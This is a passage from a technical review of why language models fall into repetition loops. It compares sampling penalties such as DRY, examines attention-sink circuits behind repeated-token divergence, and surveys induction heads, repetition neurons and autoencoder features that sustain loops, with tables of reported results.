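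For the second stage, Lee and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the probability of a repetitive text. They multiply the risk of entering a loop by the probability of staying in it at each step, raised to the power of the number of steps. If the entry risk is 20 per cent and the model has to stay in the loop for 60 steps, with a probability of 0.99 at each, the limit is 11 per cent. Halving the entry risk lowers the limit to 5.5 per cent, while reducing the probability of staying to 0.97 lowers it to 3.2 per cent. However, the formula allows for only one entry, and a text that leaves a loop may enter it again.

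The probability of staying in the loop depends on which candidates top-p keeps. If the kept candidates that continue the loop have a combined probability of *a*, and those that leave it have *e*, the model stays with probability *a*/(*a* + *e*). The model is locked in the loop when *e* is zero. Making rare words more probable doesn't help if they remain below the cut-off, so the training has to strengthen alternatives that are already plausible.

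Lee and colleagues train a pruned model on pairs of continuations from the point where a loop began, one repetitive and one normal, so that it gives the normal one a higher probability. A second method trains the pruned model to imitate the unpruned model, mainly where the unpruned model is confident. Together, the two methods reduced the share of repetitive texts from a pruned Llama-3.1-8B from 7.3 to 0.6 per cent, but slightly worsened its predictions of ordinary text. In a forced test, the trained model's probability of staying in the loop also rose more slowly. However, this test stopped at ten copies, and many of the units in the longer measurements had not yet locked by that point.

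### Penalties with and without a ceiling

Most programs offer a penalty that lowers the logits of tokens already in the context. A presence penalty subtracts the same amount from the logit of every token that has appeared, and a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each appearance.

A penalty of *D* lowers the log-odds of the loop's next token by at most *D*. With top-p at 0.9, the token therefore stays locked if its log-odds were at least 2.2 + *D* before the penalty. Penalties of 1, 2 and 3 raise the probability needed for a lock from 0.9 to 0.961, 0.985 and 0.9945, respectively. In many loops, self-reinforcement pushes the token's probability above all of these values, so a bounded penalty often only delays the lock.

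A frequency penalty has no fixed ceiling if it counts tokens over the whole context, but programs often count only the last 64 tokens. In a loop of 20 tokens, a token that occurs once per copy appears at most four times in that window, so at 0.5 per appearance its total penalty never exceeds 2.

A growing penalty must eventually allow tokens that have not yet appeared, because it does not apply to them. Suppose these unused tokens have a combined probability of one in a million, and the loop's token has nearly all the rest. The lock must break once the penalty exceeds ln(1,000,000) − 2.2, or 11.6. A frequency penalty of 0.5 over the whole context exceeds that value at the 24th copy.

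Chen and Wang's measurements follow this division. The table shows the percentage of units locked during the last ten copies, with top-p at 0.9 and each penalty in turn. Gemma-2-2B has its own column because it locked much less often than the others.

| Penalty | Ten models | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88–100 | 71 |
| Presence, 1.0 | 77–100 | 19 |
| Frequency, 0.5, last 64 tokens | 56–99 | 15 |
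| Frequency, whole context | 0 | 0 |

Because a frequency penalty grows over the whole context, it also penalizes common words and punctuation in good text. With a penalty of only 0.1, Llama-3.1-8B produced 43 per cent of the requested items on average, down from 66 per cent.

The widely used multiplicative penalty has a different defect, which is that its strength depends on the arbitrary zero point of the model's logits. It divides positive logits by a constant and multiplies negative ones by it. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but changes the size of the penalty. With a constant of 1.3, a logit of 12 loses 2.8. If every logit were 10 higher, the same token would have a logit of 22 and lose 5.1, although its probability before the penalty would be the same.

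Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, tested repetition penalties by shifting the logits of five models up and down by 5. At a penalty constant of 1.3, between 58 and 96 per cent of the tokens chosen by greedy decoding differed between the two versions. The penalty also damaged text that requires repetition. On 200 real-world JSON formats, the share of valid output from a 7-billion-parameter coding model fell from 97 to 23 per cent, because the penalty made the quotation marks and brackets that JSON requires less likely. At a constant of 1.1, 95.5 per cent of the output was still valid.

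### The DRY sampler and structured text

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is a penalty designed to leave useful repetition alone. It compares the end of the text with earlier passages and penalises a token only if the token would extend an exact match. If the match is *M* tokens long, the default penalty is

$$0.8\times 1.75^{\,M-2}$$

for *M* of at least 2. It grows from 0.8 for a match of two tokens to 4.3 for five and 70 for ten. Certain characters, called sequence breakers, stop the comparison. The defaults are the line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk, and DRY never penalises the tokens that contain them.

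Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, showed that the breakers reduce how often DRY penalises required formatting tokens. In structured text from a 7-billion-parameter model, DRY penalised such a token at 28 per cent of steps without breakers and 1.2 per cent with them.

Across three models, DRY reduced the share of tokens that extended an earlier match of at least four tokens, from 12.4 to 6.5 per cent. A control that changed random tokens equally often had almost no effect. DRY also roughly halved this share in two larger models, with 70 and 120 billion parameters. These figures measure any exact reuse of a short passage, and the outputs in the main tests were at most 256 tokens long, so the results don't show whether DRY can end a loop that would otherwise run for thousands of tokens.

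Chen and Wang found a type of loop that the penalty cannot end. Breakers, such as colons and quotation marks, stop the comparison, so a match can never be longer than the stretch of text since the last breaker. If the longest stretch without a breaker in the loop unit has *g* tokens, the last of them has only *g* − 1 tokens before it to match, so the penalty has a fixed maximum however many times the unit repeats. A tool call such as {"job": 5521, "action": "check"} has a breaker every few tokens. With at most four tokens between breakers, the penalty can never exceed 1.4.

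To test this, they inserted a colon after every *g* tokens of ordinary sentences and repeated the resulting text. The table covers all eleven models and includes only units that were locked without DRY.

| Tokens between colons (*g*) | Largest possible penalty | Still locked with DRY |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 387 of 387 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 392 of 398 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 385 of 410 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 249 of 407 |
| 8 | 13.1 | 1 of 415 |
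| 12 | 123 | 0 of 412 |

When the inserted characters were semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY unlocked all 2,843 units, so the colons themselves made the difference. The change between six and eight tokens also fits the earlier curves. With a penalty of 4.3, log-odds of 6.5 are enough for a lock, and ten of the eleven models had a median above that after 200 copies. With a penalty of 13.1, a lock requires log-odds of 15.3, which only two models reached.

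Loops in freely written text showed the same boundary. DRY left 199 loops in six models, and none had more than seven tokens between breakers. One of these models, with 35 billion parameters, looped in 4.5 per cent of texts, compared with 15.6 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model on the same prompts, but DRY still left four loops in its texts. DRY may push a model from one kind of loop into another. In four of the runs, turning DRY on increased the number of loops with at most five tokens between breakers from 70 to 83, while loops with eight or more tokens between breakers, or with no breaker, disappeared.

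### Counting copies, and what it costs

Chen and Wang propose a penalty based on the number of copies. For each candidate token, it counts the earlier places in the last 4,096 tokens where the same 24 tokens came before that candidate, ignoring breakers. If the count *c* is at least 2, the penalty is

$$0.8\times 3^{\,c-2}$$

The penalty reaches 7.2 at four earlier occurrences, 21.6 at five and 64.8 at six. In the forced tests, a penalty of 37.6 would have been enough to break any lock, so the penalty at six occurrences would have broken all of them.

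They tried this count term both alongside DRY and in place of DRY's own penalty. The table gives the loops in 1,800 structured texts from five models, the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the number of successes in 160 attempts at verbatim copying tasks. The last two columns list the result for Qwen3-4B first, then the result for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Penalty | Loops | Loops reaching the limit | MATH-500 | Copying |
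|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 348 | 319 | 83.0 / 50.2 | 126 / 120 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 | 68.8 / 38.8 | 29 / 17 |
| DRY and count term | 34 | 0 | 69.4 / 39.4 | 18 / 10 |
| Count term only | 92 | 1 | 83.2 / 49.2 | 76 / 62 |

The count term almost eliminates endless loops. The loss of mathematical accuracy comes from DRY, because derivations frequently repeat expressions and DRY starts to act after two matching tokens. In one case, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a+5)(b+2) and then gave (a+5)(a+2) as its answer. Of the 85 problems it no longer solved under DRY, 58 reached the token limit.

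Weidmann and colleagues had found no such loss of accuracy. Llama-3-70B solved 92.1 per cent of GSM8K's school-level problems without DRY and 92.0 per cent with it. On the same set, Chen and Wang measured losses of 2.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 5.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. The larger model may be better at finding another way to write the same step. Weidmann and colleagues also limited DRY's lookback to 1,024 tokens. With that limit, Qwen3-4B recovered 5 points on MATH-500 but stayed 9.2 points below its normal accuracy. The settings therefore explain part of the disagreement, and the harder problems probably explain some of the rest.

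With the count term alone, texts from four of the five models contained 4 to 6.5 percentage points fewer of the requested items than with DRY, because DRY also pushes a model towards new entries. Every version also makes copying worse. In ten tasks, each record had to contain the same note of more than 25 tokens, and both models scored zero with DRY. The models added extra spaces to the later copies, which broke the exact match and made the records wrong.

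Penalizing exact matches can also turn an exact loop into one with small variations. When Chen and Wang added the count term to DRY, the share of Qwen3-4B's texts that had no exact loop but consisted mostly of near-duplicate lines rose from 8.9 to 12.2 per cent. The share with either kind of repetition still fell, from 21.1 to 14.4 per cent.

Such a penalty could cause errors in the agent that polls a server, because its task requires making the same call up to 400 times. If each call contains a long enough identical passage and the sampler counts earlier turns, the penalty would already be 64.8 on the seventh call. The agent might then change the job number only because the penalty had made the correct digits too improbable.

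## Studies of attention sinks and repeated single words

When a context fills with copies of a sentence, the probability of another copy usually rises. But after hundreds of copies of a single word, some models stop repeating it and write something unrelated. The best-developed explanation of this repeated-token divergence involves the attention sink that most models form at the first token.

### Why models form attention sinks

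An attention head's weights sum to one, so the head must put weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. If most of that weight goes to a token with a very short value vector, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that the first token plays this role in LLaMA3-8B. Its value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, and its keys point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which gives it high attention scores.

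For example, one attention head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the beginning-of-sequence marker, a special token that many models place before the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an "if-else" rule whose default is to do almost nothing.

They also argue that sinks keep the representations of different tokens distinct. Each attention layer mixes information from several tokens, so after many layers the representations could become too similar to be useful. To test this, they changed one word in a sentence, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The change altered the other tokens' representations much more when they had removed the beginning-of-sequence marker. Larger models should need more of this protection, and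 in Llama 3.1 405B about 80 per cent of heads form strong sinks.

The evidence on fluency comes from attempts to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, surged once the first tokens dropped out of the window. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 brought it back to normal. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks worked about as well, so the content of the first tokens hardly matters.

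A model trained with sinks depends on them, but sinks are not essential to language modelling. Gu and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to one. They defined the sink rate as the share of heads in which the first token received more than 30 per cent of the attention on average. It was 45 per cent with softmax and 2.5 per cent with sigmoid attention, but the two models predicted text almost equally well.

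### How a model recognises the first token

Rotary position embedding encodes the distance between two tokens but does not mark any token as the first. Yona and colleagues worked out how LLaMA-2 identifies the first token anyway. In the first attention layer, a token's query and its own key are nearly at right angles, so the heads attend more to other tokens. The first token has no earlier token to attend to, so all its attention weight falls on itself. Its output therefore contains only its own value, while a later token's output normally mixes the values of several tokens.

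This difference marks the first token. After the first attention layer, first tokens and later tokens occupy two separate regions, and a single neuron in the following feed-forward block can separate them perfectly. In the next layer, two "sink neurons" respond to the mark by adding very large numbers to the first token's residual stream. These numbers, called massive activations, draw the attention of later layers to that token.

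Experiments by other groups support both steps. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) forced the sixteenth token of ordinary text to attend only to itself. That token's sink rate rose from 0.1 to 74 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B and from zero to 51 per cent in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4 to 15 per cent in Mistral-7B. Intervening in three early layers produced at least 90 per cent of the effect. Changing the position information in the first token's key made little difference to its sink in most models.

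In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed what the first feed-forward block adds to the first token in LLaMA3-8B. The first token's residual stream then stayed no more than twice as large as those of the other tokens, and the sink rate fell to zero from 85–100 per cent, depending on the layer.

### What a run of one word does to this circuit

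All copies of a repeated word share the same value vector, so in the first attention layer, a late copy in a long run has almost the same output as the word on its own, as the theorem on repeated tokens predicts. The model therefore marks that copy as it marks the first token, even if a prompt comes before the run.

Yona and colleagues tracked the norm of the residual stream, a measure of its overall size, at the layer with the sink neurons. The norm rose with the number of copies until it was close to that of the beginning-of-sequence marker. The number of copies needed to create a sink varied considerably.

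| Model | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,200 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 |

The word matters too. In LLaMA-2, runs of "Another", "bit" and "dust" created no sinks, and Yona and colleagues do not know why.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a sink by the mismatch between the attention a token receives and the information it carries. High attention to the copies would therefore not be enough to identify them as sinks, since earlier copies are useful to a model that has to repeat a word. The copies' large norms are stronger evidence, because they link the copies to the neurons that normally act on the first token.

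Once the copies have this mark, later layers process them much like the start of a text, and the output can diverge and end in a new repetition loop. In one example, LLaMA-1 moved from "poem" to "poetry" and "rhymes" and then wrote "rhyming" over and over. In another, it went from "poem" to a passage about the United States in the 19th century and soon began repeating sentences from that passage. Researchers have also used divergence to expose memorised training data.

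The least certain part of the explanation is how large activations lead to unrelated text. The model might predict an ordinary continuation of the word, as if a new document had just begun. That would explain the passage about the 19th century better than it would explain the drift from "poem" to "rhyming", which stayed close to the original word.

Attention sinks may not explain every case. Yona and colleagues report that Pythia-12B diverged in one example after only 50 copies, far fewer than any number in the table, but they did not identify sink neurons in that model. In repeated-token experiments by Kiya and colleagues, a smaller Pythia model responded least of the five models.

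### Removing and correcting the sink neurons

To test whether the same neurons act on the first token and on repeated tokens, Yona and colleagues set the output of LLaMA-2's sink neurons to zero on an input containing 1,200 repeats of six different tokens. The large norms dropped sharply for the repeated tokens and for the beginning-of-sequence marker. Removing the corresponding neurons had a similar effect in LLaMA-1, Llama-3 and Mistral. This is good causal evidence for the origin of the large norms, but it does not show how the text the model writes is affected.

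Removing the neurons entirely would also destroy the normal sink, so the paper's correction is narrower. While the model reads its input, the program records a sink neuron's activation at the second token, which is normally not a sink. It then sets the neuron to the same activation at every later token, including those the model generates, so only the first token can still become a sink through that neuron.

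After this correction, a model told to repeat "company" kept repeating it. This links the neuron to divergence itself, but the evidence is a few examples. Yona and colleagues do not report how often the models diverged with and without the correction. They did measure the correction's effect on five standard benchmarks, shown here in percentage points.

| Benchmark | LLaMA-1-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
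|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

The paper calls these changes negligible, which is fair for the LLaMA models except for one loss of 1.83 points. Mistral did slightly worse on all five. One possible reason is that some models also form sinks at full stops and line breaks, and the correction would suppress those sinks along with the harmful ones.

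### Why the sink disappears in some tests

Gu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite of what Yona and colleagues describe. They measured the first token's sink rate in natural text, random tokens, and one token repeated throughout the sequence. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77 | 70 | 62 |
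| Mistral-7B | 97 | 75 | 0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92 | 90 | 0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99 | 91 | 0 |

In the last three models, repetition removed the sink at the first token because every token now attracted attention equally. With rotary embedding and no other text, all copies enter the first layer with identical vectors. Each copy's attention output equals their shared value vector, so the copies also leave the layer identical, and the same is true of every later layer. If the first token has massive activations, so do all the others, and the attention is divided among them.

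The sink rate cannot detect this. If 64 identical tokens split the attention evenly, the first token receives 100 per cent of its own attention, 50 per cent of the second token's, 33 per cent of the third's, and so on. The average is about 7 per cent, far below the 30 per cent threshold. A sink rate of zero therefore means that no single token dominates, but activations can still be large everywhere.

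Kiya and colleagues gave five models a sequence of 64 copies of one token and nothing else. The sink rate at the first token was zero in all five, and Llama-3.2-3B had massive activations at every position. They then put one different token into the sequence. When it came third, the two copies before it kept their massive activations, but the tokens after it did not. The sink at the first token also returned, with a rate of 69 to 80 per cent depending on the position of the different token.

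The length of the runs probably explains the apparent conflict between this last result and the finding that a run can become a set of sinks even after a prompt. Kiya and colleagues tested sequences of up to 256 tokens, whereas Yona and colleagues needed at least 450 copies. The different token has enough influence in a short run to make the later copies look like ordinary text, but that influence fades as the run gets longer.

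GPT-2 keeps its sink because it adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, so identical words differ before they reach the first layer. When Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors for the first and fifth positions in GPT2-XL, the sink moved to the fifth token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink to three components, one of which transforms this position vector. Models that lack any one of the three still form sinks, so sinks must be able to form in several ways. Among the models Yona and colleagues studied, only LLaMA-2 had exactly the first-layer behaviour described above.

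### From single words to whole turns

The circuit gives little reason to expect this kind of divergence when an agent's transcript fills with repeated turns. In the polling example, each status reply contains many different tokens, and a first-layer head mixes their different values however often the reply recurs. With more copies, the output for the word "pending" approaches an average over the whole repeated turn. That average differs from the value of "pending" alone, so the circuit does not mark the word as a first token.

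Two results fit this reasoning, though neither tests it directly. In experiments by Kiya and colleagues, a single different token was enough to end the massive activations. In Chen and Wang's tests with repeated sentences, the probability of the next copy stayed high. A test with repeated turns would have to measure the norms and the output together over thousands of tokens.

Agents can still encounter long runs of a single token. A tool might return a table padded with spaces, a separator made of thousands of dashes, or a damaged file full of zeros. A tokenizer may combine several of these characters into one token, which shortens the run but leaves its tokens identical. The model then has to continue with other text, which differs from repeating a word on request. The tokens after the run would probably not have massive activations, but they could still attend to the many sinks inside it.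 These experiments do not show how much that would disturb an answer.

### Gated attention and built-in sinks

Several recent designs reduce sinks or give the model a substitute for them. Gated attention multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current token. A head can then output almost nothing without placing its attention weight on the first token. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models with 15 billion parameters. The gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent and the average peak activation from 1,053 to 94.

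The gate should not help the first attention layer distinguish a run of one repeated word from a single token, because copies of a word have identical vectors at that point and therefore identical gate values. Any protection would have to come later, from the absence of massive activations or of heads that rely on a sink. Weakening the activations does not necessarily remove the sink. When Qiu and colleagues applied the gate to the value vectors instead, the peak activation fell to 125, but the first token still received 29.7 per cent of the attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, also separated massive activations from attention sinks by changing where the network normalises its activations.

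OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models have a built-in sink. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes it as an extra term in the denominator of the softmax, where *s* is a number that the model learns. If $x_i$ is the score of token *i*, its weight is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{s}+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The weights on real tokens now sum to less than one. If every copy of a repeated word has a score equal to *s*, a lone token receives half of the total weight, two copies together receive two thirds, and 1,000 copies receive 99.9 per cent. The head's output is therefore almost twice as large for a long run as for a lone token, whereas ordinary softmax gives the same output for both. A later layer could use this difference to recognise the real first token.

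Attention maps in *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this calculation. When the input was one repeated token, Llama 2 and Bloom lost their sink at the first token, but GPT-OSS kept it. The maps do not show whether GPT-OSS can also repeat a word for longer than the other two models without diverging.

A built-in sink does not always replace the first token as the main sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar learned term that absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left the term out of their final design.

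Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with a one-million-token context window, differs even more from the models in which Yona and colleagues found their circuit. According to Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 69 of its 93 layers summarise the earlier text in a fixed-size state, and the other 24 use gated attention. They note that Kimi's developers published benchmark scores for this design but no measurements of attention sinks. Their own experiments are weak evidence about a model of Kimi K3's size, because they used models with about a million parameters and did not reproduce the published effect of gating.

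Searches of recent preprints found no test of repeated-token divergence in a model with gated attention. Such a test would need well over the 4,000 copies that Llama-3-8B required, since that model needed four times as many as LLaMA-2. It would also need to record both the output and the attention weights, because a model could lose its sinks and still fail to repeat a word.

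## Studies of the copying components that sustain loops

Repeated sentences or tool calls can make another copy more likely only if some part of the network finds the earlier copies and identifies the token that comes next in them. Most explanations start with the induction head, which models also use for ordinary copying, such as writing the same job number correctly in every call.

### How an induction head copies

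Take the sequence A B C A B, in which each letter stands for a token. If the pattern continues, the next token is C. Two attention heads in different layers can find it together, by the steps that *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes:

1. In an earlier layer, one head copies information about each token into the residual stream of the token after it. The stream at C then records that B came just before.
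2. At the last B, the induction head looks for tokens that came just after a B. C is the only one, so it receives most of the head's attention.
3. The head's output raises the logit of C.

Once the model has written C, the head attends to the token that came after an earlier C, which is the second A. Each copied token sets up the next match. The circuit does not depend on what the tokens mean, so it also works on random strings.

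After A B C A B C A B there are two matching Cs, and after *n* complete copies there are *n*. Suppose that the loop unit has *L* tokens, that *k* tokens of other text come before the copies, and that a simplified head gives each matching token a score *s* higher than every other token. Leaving out the unfinished copy at the end, the matching tokens together receive this share of the head's attention:

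$$\frac{n\,e^{s}}{n\,e^{s}+n(L-1)+k}$$

If *L* is 10, *k* is 1,000 and *s* is 5, all invented values, the share of attention is 13 per cent after one copy, 42 per cent after five, 72 per cent after 20 and 89 per cent after 100. It can't exceed 94 per cent, because each copy also adds nine tokens that don't match. The measured probability curves also rise steeply and then flatten, though a head's share of attention is only one of many influences on a token's probability.

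Real heads differ in how they distribute attention over several matches. Saanum (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* repeated seven times and inspected the induction heads in one layer. One head attended mostly to the latest copy, while another spread its attention about equally over all of them. The formula describes the second head, but for the first, a hundredth copy adds little because one recent match is enough.

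A match on a single token can also be ambiguous, as with the two uses of "the" in a loop of "He looked at the door and at the window". Saanum concludes that the representations an induction head uses must already help it distinguish informative contexts from uninformative ones.

In the polling example, the reply "ready" first appears at check 301, but the closing bracket and end-of-turn marker after it also ended the 300 earlier replies, and each of those was followed by another check. An induction head that matched only the most recent tokens would therefore push the model toward another check. To restart the service, the model needs other heads that carry the word "ready" forward and outweigh the copying.

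### Loops from copied examples and loops from ordinary text

Mahaut and Franzon (2025) asked whether all loops depend on this kind of copying. Working mainly with Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they compared natural passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text, with prompts containing examples that required the model to copy. Every copying prompt led to repetition, as did 82.5 per cent of the natural passages. The resulting loops looked alike but differed in several ways inside the network.

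Loops after natural text and copying from examples developed at different stages of training. The loops appeared early, before the model had any identifiable circuit for them. Copying from examples relied on a set of attention heads that specialised gradually during training.

Only a few attention heads became strongly active in the copying condition, whereas after natural text, activity was spread across many heads and attention went disproportionately to tokens that carry little information.

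In the first version of the study, the model was confident from the early cycles of a natural loop. With copying prompts, its confidence started low and rose sharply around the second cycle, when the context presumably held enough structure for copying. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the copying circuit in the later version as operating with high confidence. This matches the first version's results from the second cycle on, but not the low initial confidence with copying prompts.

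Mahaut and Franzon also replaced greedy decoding with top-p sampling after giving the model several cycles of a loop. In the copying condition, the model mostly continued the loop that greedy decoding would have produced. After natural text, it still repeated itself but often with different words, so sampling changed the content of the loop without removing its cause.

They infer two mechanisms from these differences. The first finds an earlier sequence and copies it. The second operates when the model cannot retrieve anything relevant from its context. Attention then settles on uninformative tokens, and the model falls back on repetition. Under this second account, the retrieval failure starts the repetition, not an overly strong copying head.

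The evidence for the copying mechanism is stronger than the evidence for the fallback. Heads also attend to uninformative tokens in ordinary text, as in the attention sinks that Yona and colleagues traced to particular neurons, so this attention pattern may not cause loops. The absence of a clear circuit may only mean that the behavior depends on many components. The division between the two mechanisms was weaker in Pythia-70M, which relied on the same two heads in both conditions. Mahaut and Franzon had to examine the 6.9-billion-parameter model at reduced numerical precision, which made its attention results harder to interpret.

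The two mechanisms could follow one another in a single loop. Natural loops and copying loops became more similar in later cycles, with high confidence in both. A failure to find useful context might produce the first repeated sentence, and the induction heads would then have repeated text to match. This would help explain why a model can enter a loop for one reason and stay in it for another. It also suggests that weakening the copying heads would shorten some loops without preventing them from starting.

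### Switching off heads and neurons

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, attribute loops to overactive induction heads. In their account, these heads dominate the logits and suppress the contributions of other heads, so nearly all the probability falls on the token that continues the pattern. They propose scaling the induction heads down. An author has since withdrawn the paper's December 2025 version, so the claim that induction heads dominate needs support from other experiments.

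Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested what happens when induction heads are missing. They also examined repetition neurons, units in the feed-forward blocks that become more active when a text begins to repeat. To find these neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, they collected 1,000 repetitive texts and compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the repetition began and the 30 tokens after. To find induction heads, they repeated random 50-token sequences four times and measured how strongly each head attended to the matching places in earlier copies.

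Removing a copying component may also remove the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. To test this, Doan and colleagues gave the model ten labelled examples and asked it to label one more. In one task, "X H X H" had the label "Foo" because it repeats, and "Z E W F" had the label "Bar". The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of pattern items labelled correctly when they switched off 250 repetition neurons or the top 3 per cent of induction heads (31 of the model's 1,024).

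| Task (example of the pattern) | Neurons in middle layers | Neurons in last layers | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | −4 | −43 | −77 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | −2 | −56 | −77 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | −7 | −68 | −75 |
| Fruit, then animal | −2 | −38 | −53 |
| Vegetable, then vehicle | −5 | −59 | −63 |

Without the induction heads, the model correctly labelled more of the items that had no pattern, so the losses partly reflect a shift towards the other label, not just guessing. Doan and colleagues also found broken outputs when they removed more heads.

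They then took 100 texts in which greedy decoding had produced repetition and switched components off at the point where the repetition began. Switching off the top 3 per cent of induction heads sharply reduced the number of repetitive texts. Switching off larger shares brought some of the repetition back, and switching off random heads also reduced repetition somewhat. This is causal evidence that induction heads help sustain loops, but the effect is not specific enough to show that they alone do so.

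Switching off repetition neurons in the last layers reduced repetition by up to 40 per cent but greatly impaired learning from examples. Switching off those in the middle layers was a better compromise, since it also reduced repetition but only slightly lowered performance on the labelling tasks. On translation into English from Czech, German and Chinese, switching off the middle-layer neurons changed BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, by between −0.8 and +0.2 points. Switching off the last-layer neurons lowered it by 3.6 to 12 points.

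When Doan and colleagues removed the induction heads and the late neurons together, pattern recognition fell by more than 90 per cent in three of the five tasks. They interpret this as a cascade in which the heads detect a repeated structure and then activate the neurons, which promote the copied output. The result is compatible with a cascade but does not establish one, because removing two components that work in parallel could also do more damage than removing either alone. Testing the order would require switching off the heads and measuring whether the neurons still activate.

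*Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) found that the two kinds of component were concentrated in partly the same layers in Gemma-2B, but found no strong alignment in Pythia and LLaMA. A cascade does not require the components to share a layer, because a head's output stays in the residual stream for later layers to use, but the components' locations in Pythia and LLaMA give little support for one.

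### Features that make text more repetitive

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to tell what switching it off removes. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on a model's internal activity, is meant to separate these roles. It represents the activity at one layer as a sum of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. Each feature is a direction in the residual stream, and researchers can strengthen or weaken it while the model generates text.

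Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used this method to look for features that cause repetition. They first gave each model inputs such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer contributed to favouring "Jack" over "Jackson". Intermediate and final layers contributed most. They then raised the features in those layers one by one, asked the model questions, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 based on how much of the text consisted of words that occurred more than once. Ordinary text scores above zero because it repeats words such as "the". They counted a feature as a repetition feature if raising it produced a score of at least 0.4.

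The table gives the average scores on questions that ask for lists when all the repetition features in a layer are raised or switched off. For comparison, the researchers also raised an equal number of other features.

| Model and layer | Unchanged | Other features raised | Repetition features raised | Repetition features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| GPT2-small, 11 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
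| Gemma-2-2B, 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The high scores in the fourth column are partly due to how Yao and colleagues selected the features. They chose features that had made text repetitive when raised, and drew the comparison features from those that had not. The last column is better evidence, because a feature that produces repetition when artificially raised may not contribute to repetition that arises by itself. Switching the features off lowered the score in all six layers. On general-knowledge questions, where the models already repeated less, switching them off changed the score by at most 0.03.

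Turning the features off works only slightly better than ordinary sampling as a remedy on the list questions. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.13 with the features off and 0.14 with top-p sampling. The gap was wider for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.13 with the features off and 0.19 with top-p sampling.

The features that Yao and colleagues found more than once related to names, times and mathematics, which leaves some doubt about what they represent. A feature for names, raised to twice its usual level, could fill a text with the same few names without helping to find and copy earlier text. The experiments do not connect the features to induction heads, and the repeat score does not distinguish a text that overuses a name from one that repeats in an exact loop.

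### Removing the loop from the stored context

Switching off heads or features affects everything the model writes. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead removes part of the material that the model's heads can attend to, without changing the network.

The method of Xu, Wu and colleagues uses the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model need not recompute them at every step. They observed that during a loop some attention heads keep attending to a narrow stretch at the end of the text. If that stretch repeats with a fixed period, the queries and keys repeat almost exactly. Because rotary position embedding accounts only for the distance between tokens, the attention scores repeat too, and the head keeps returning nearly the same output.

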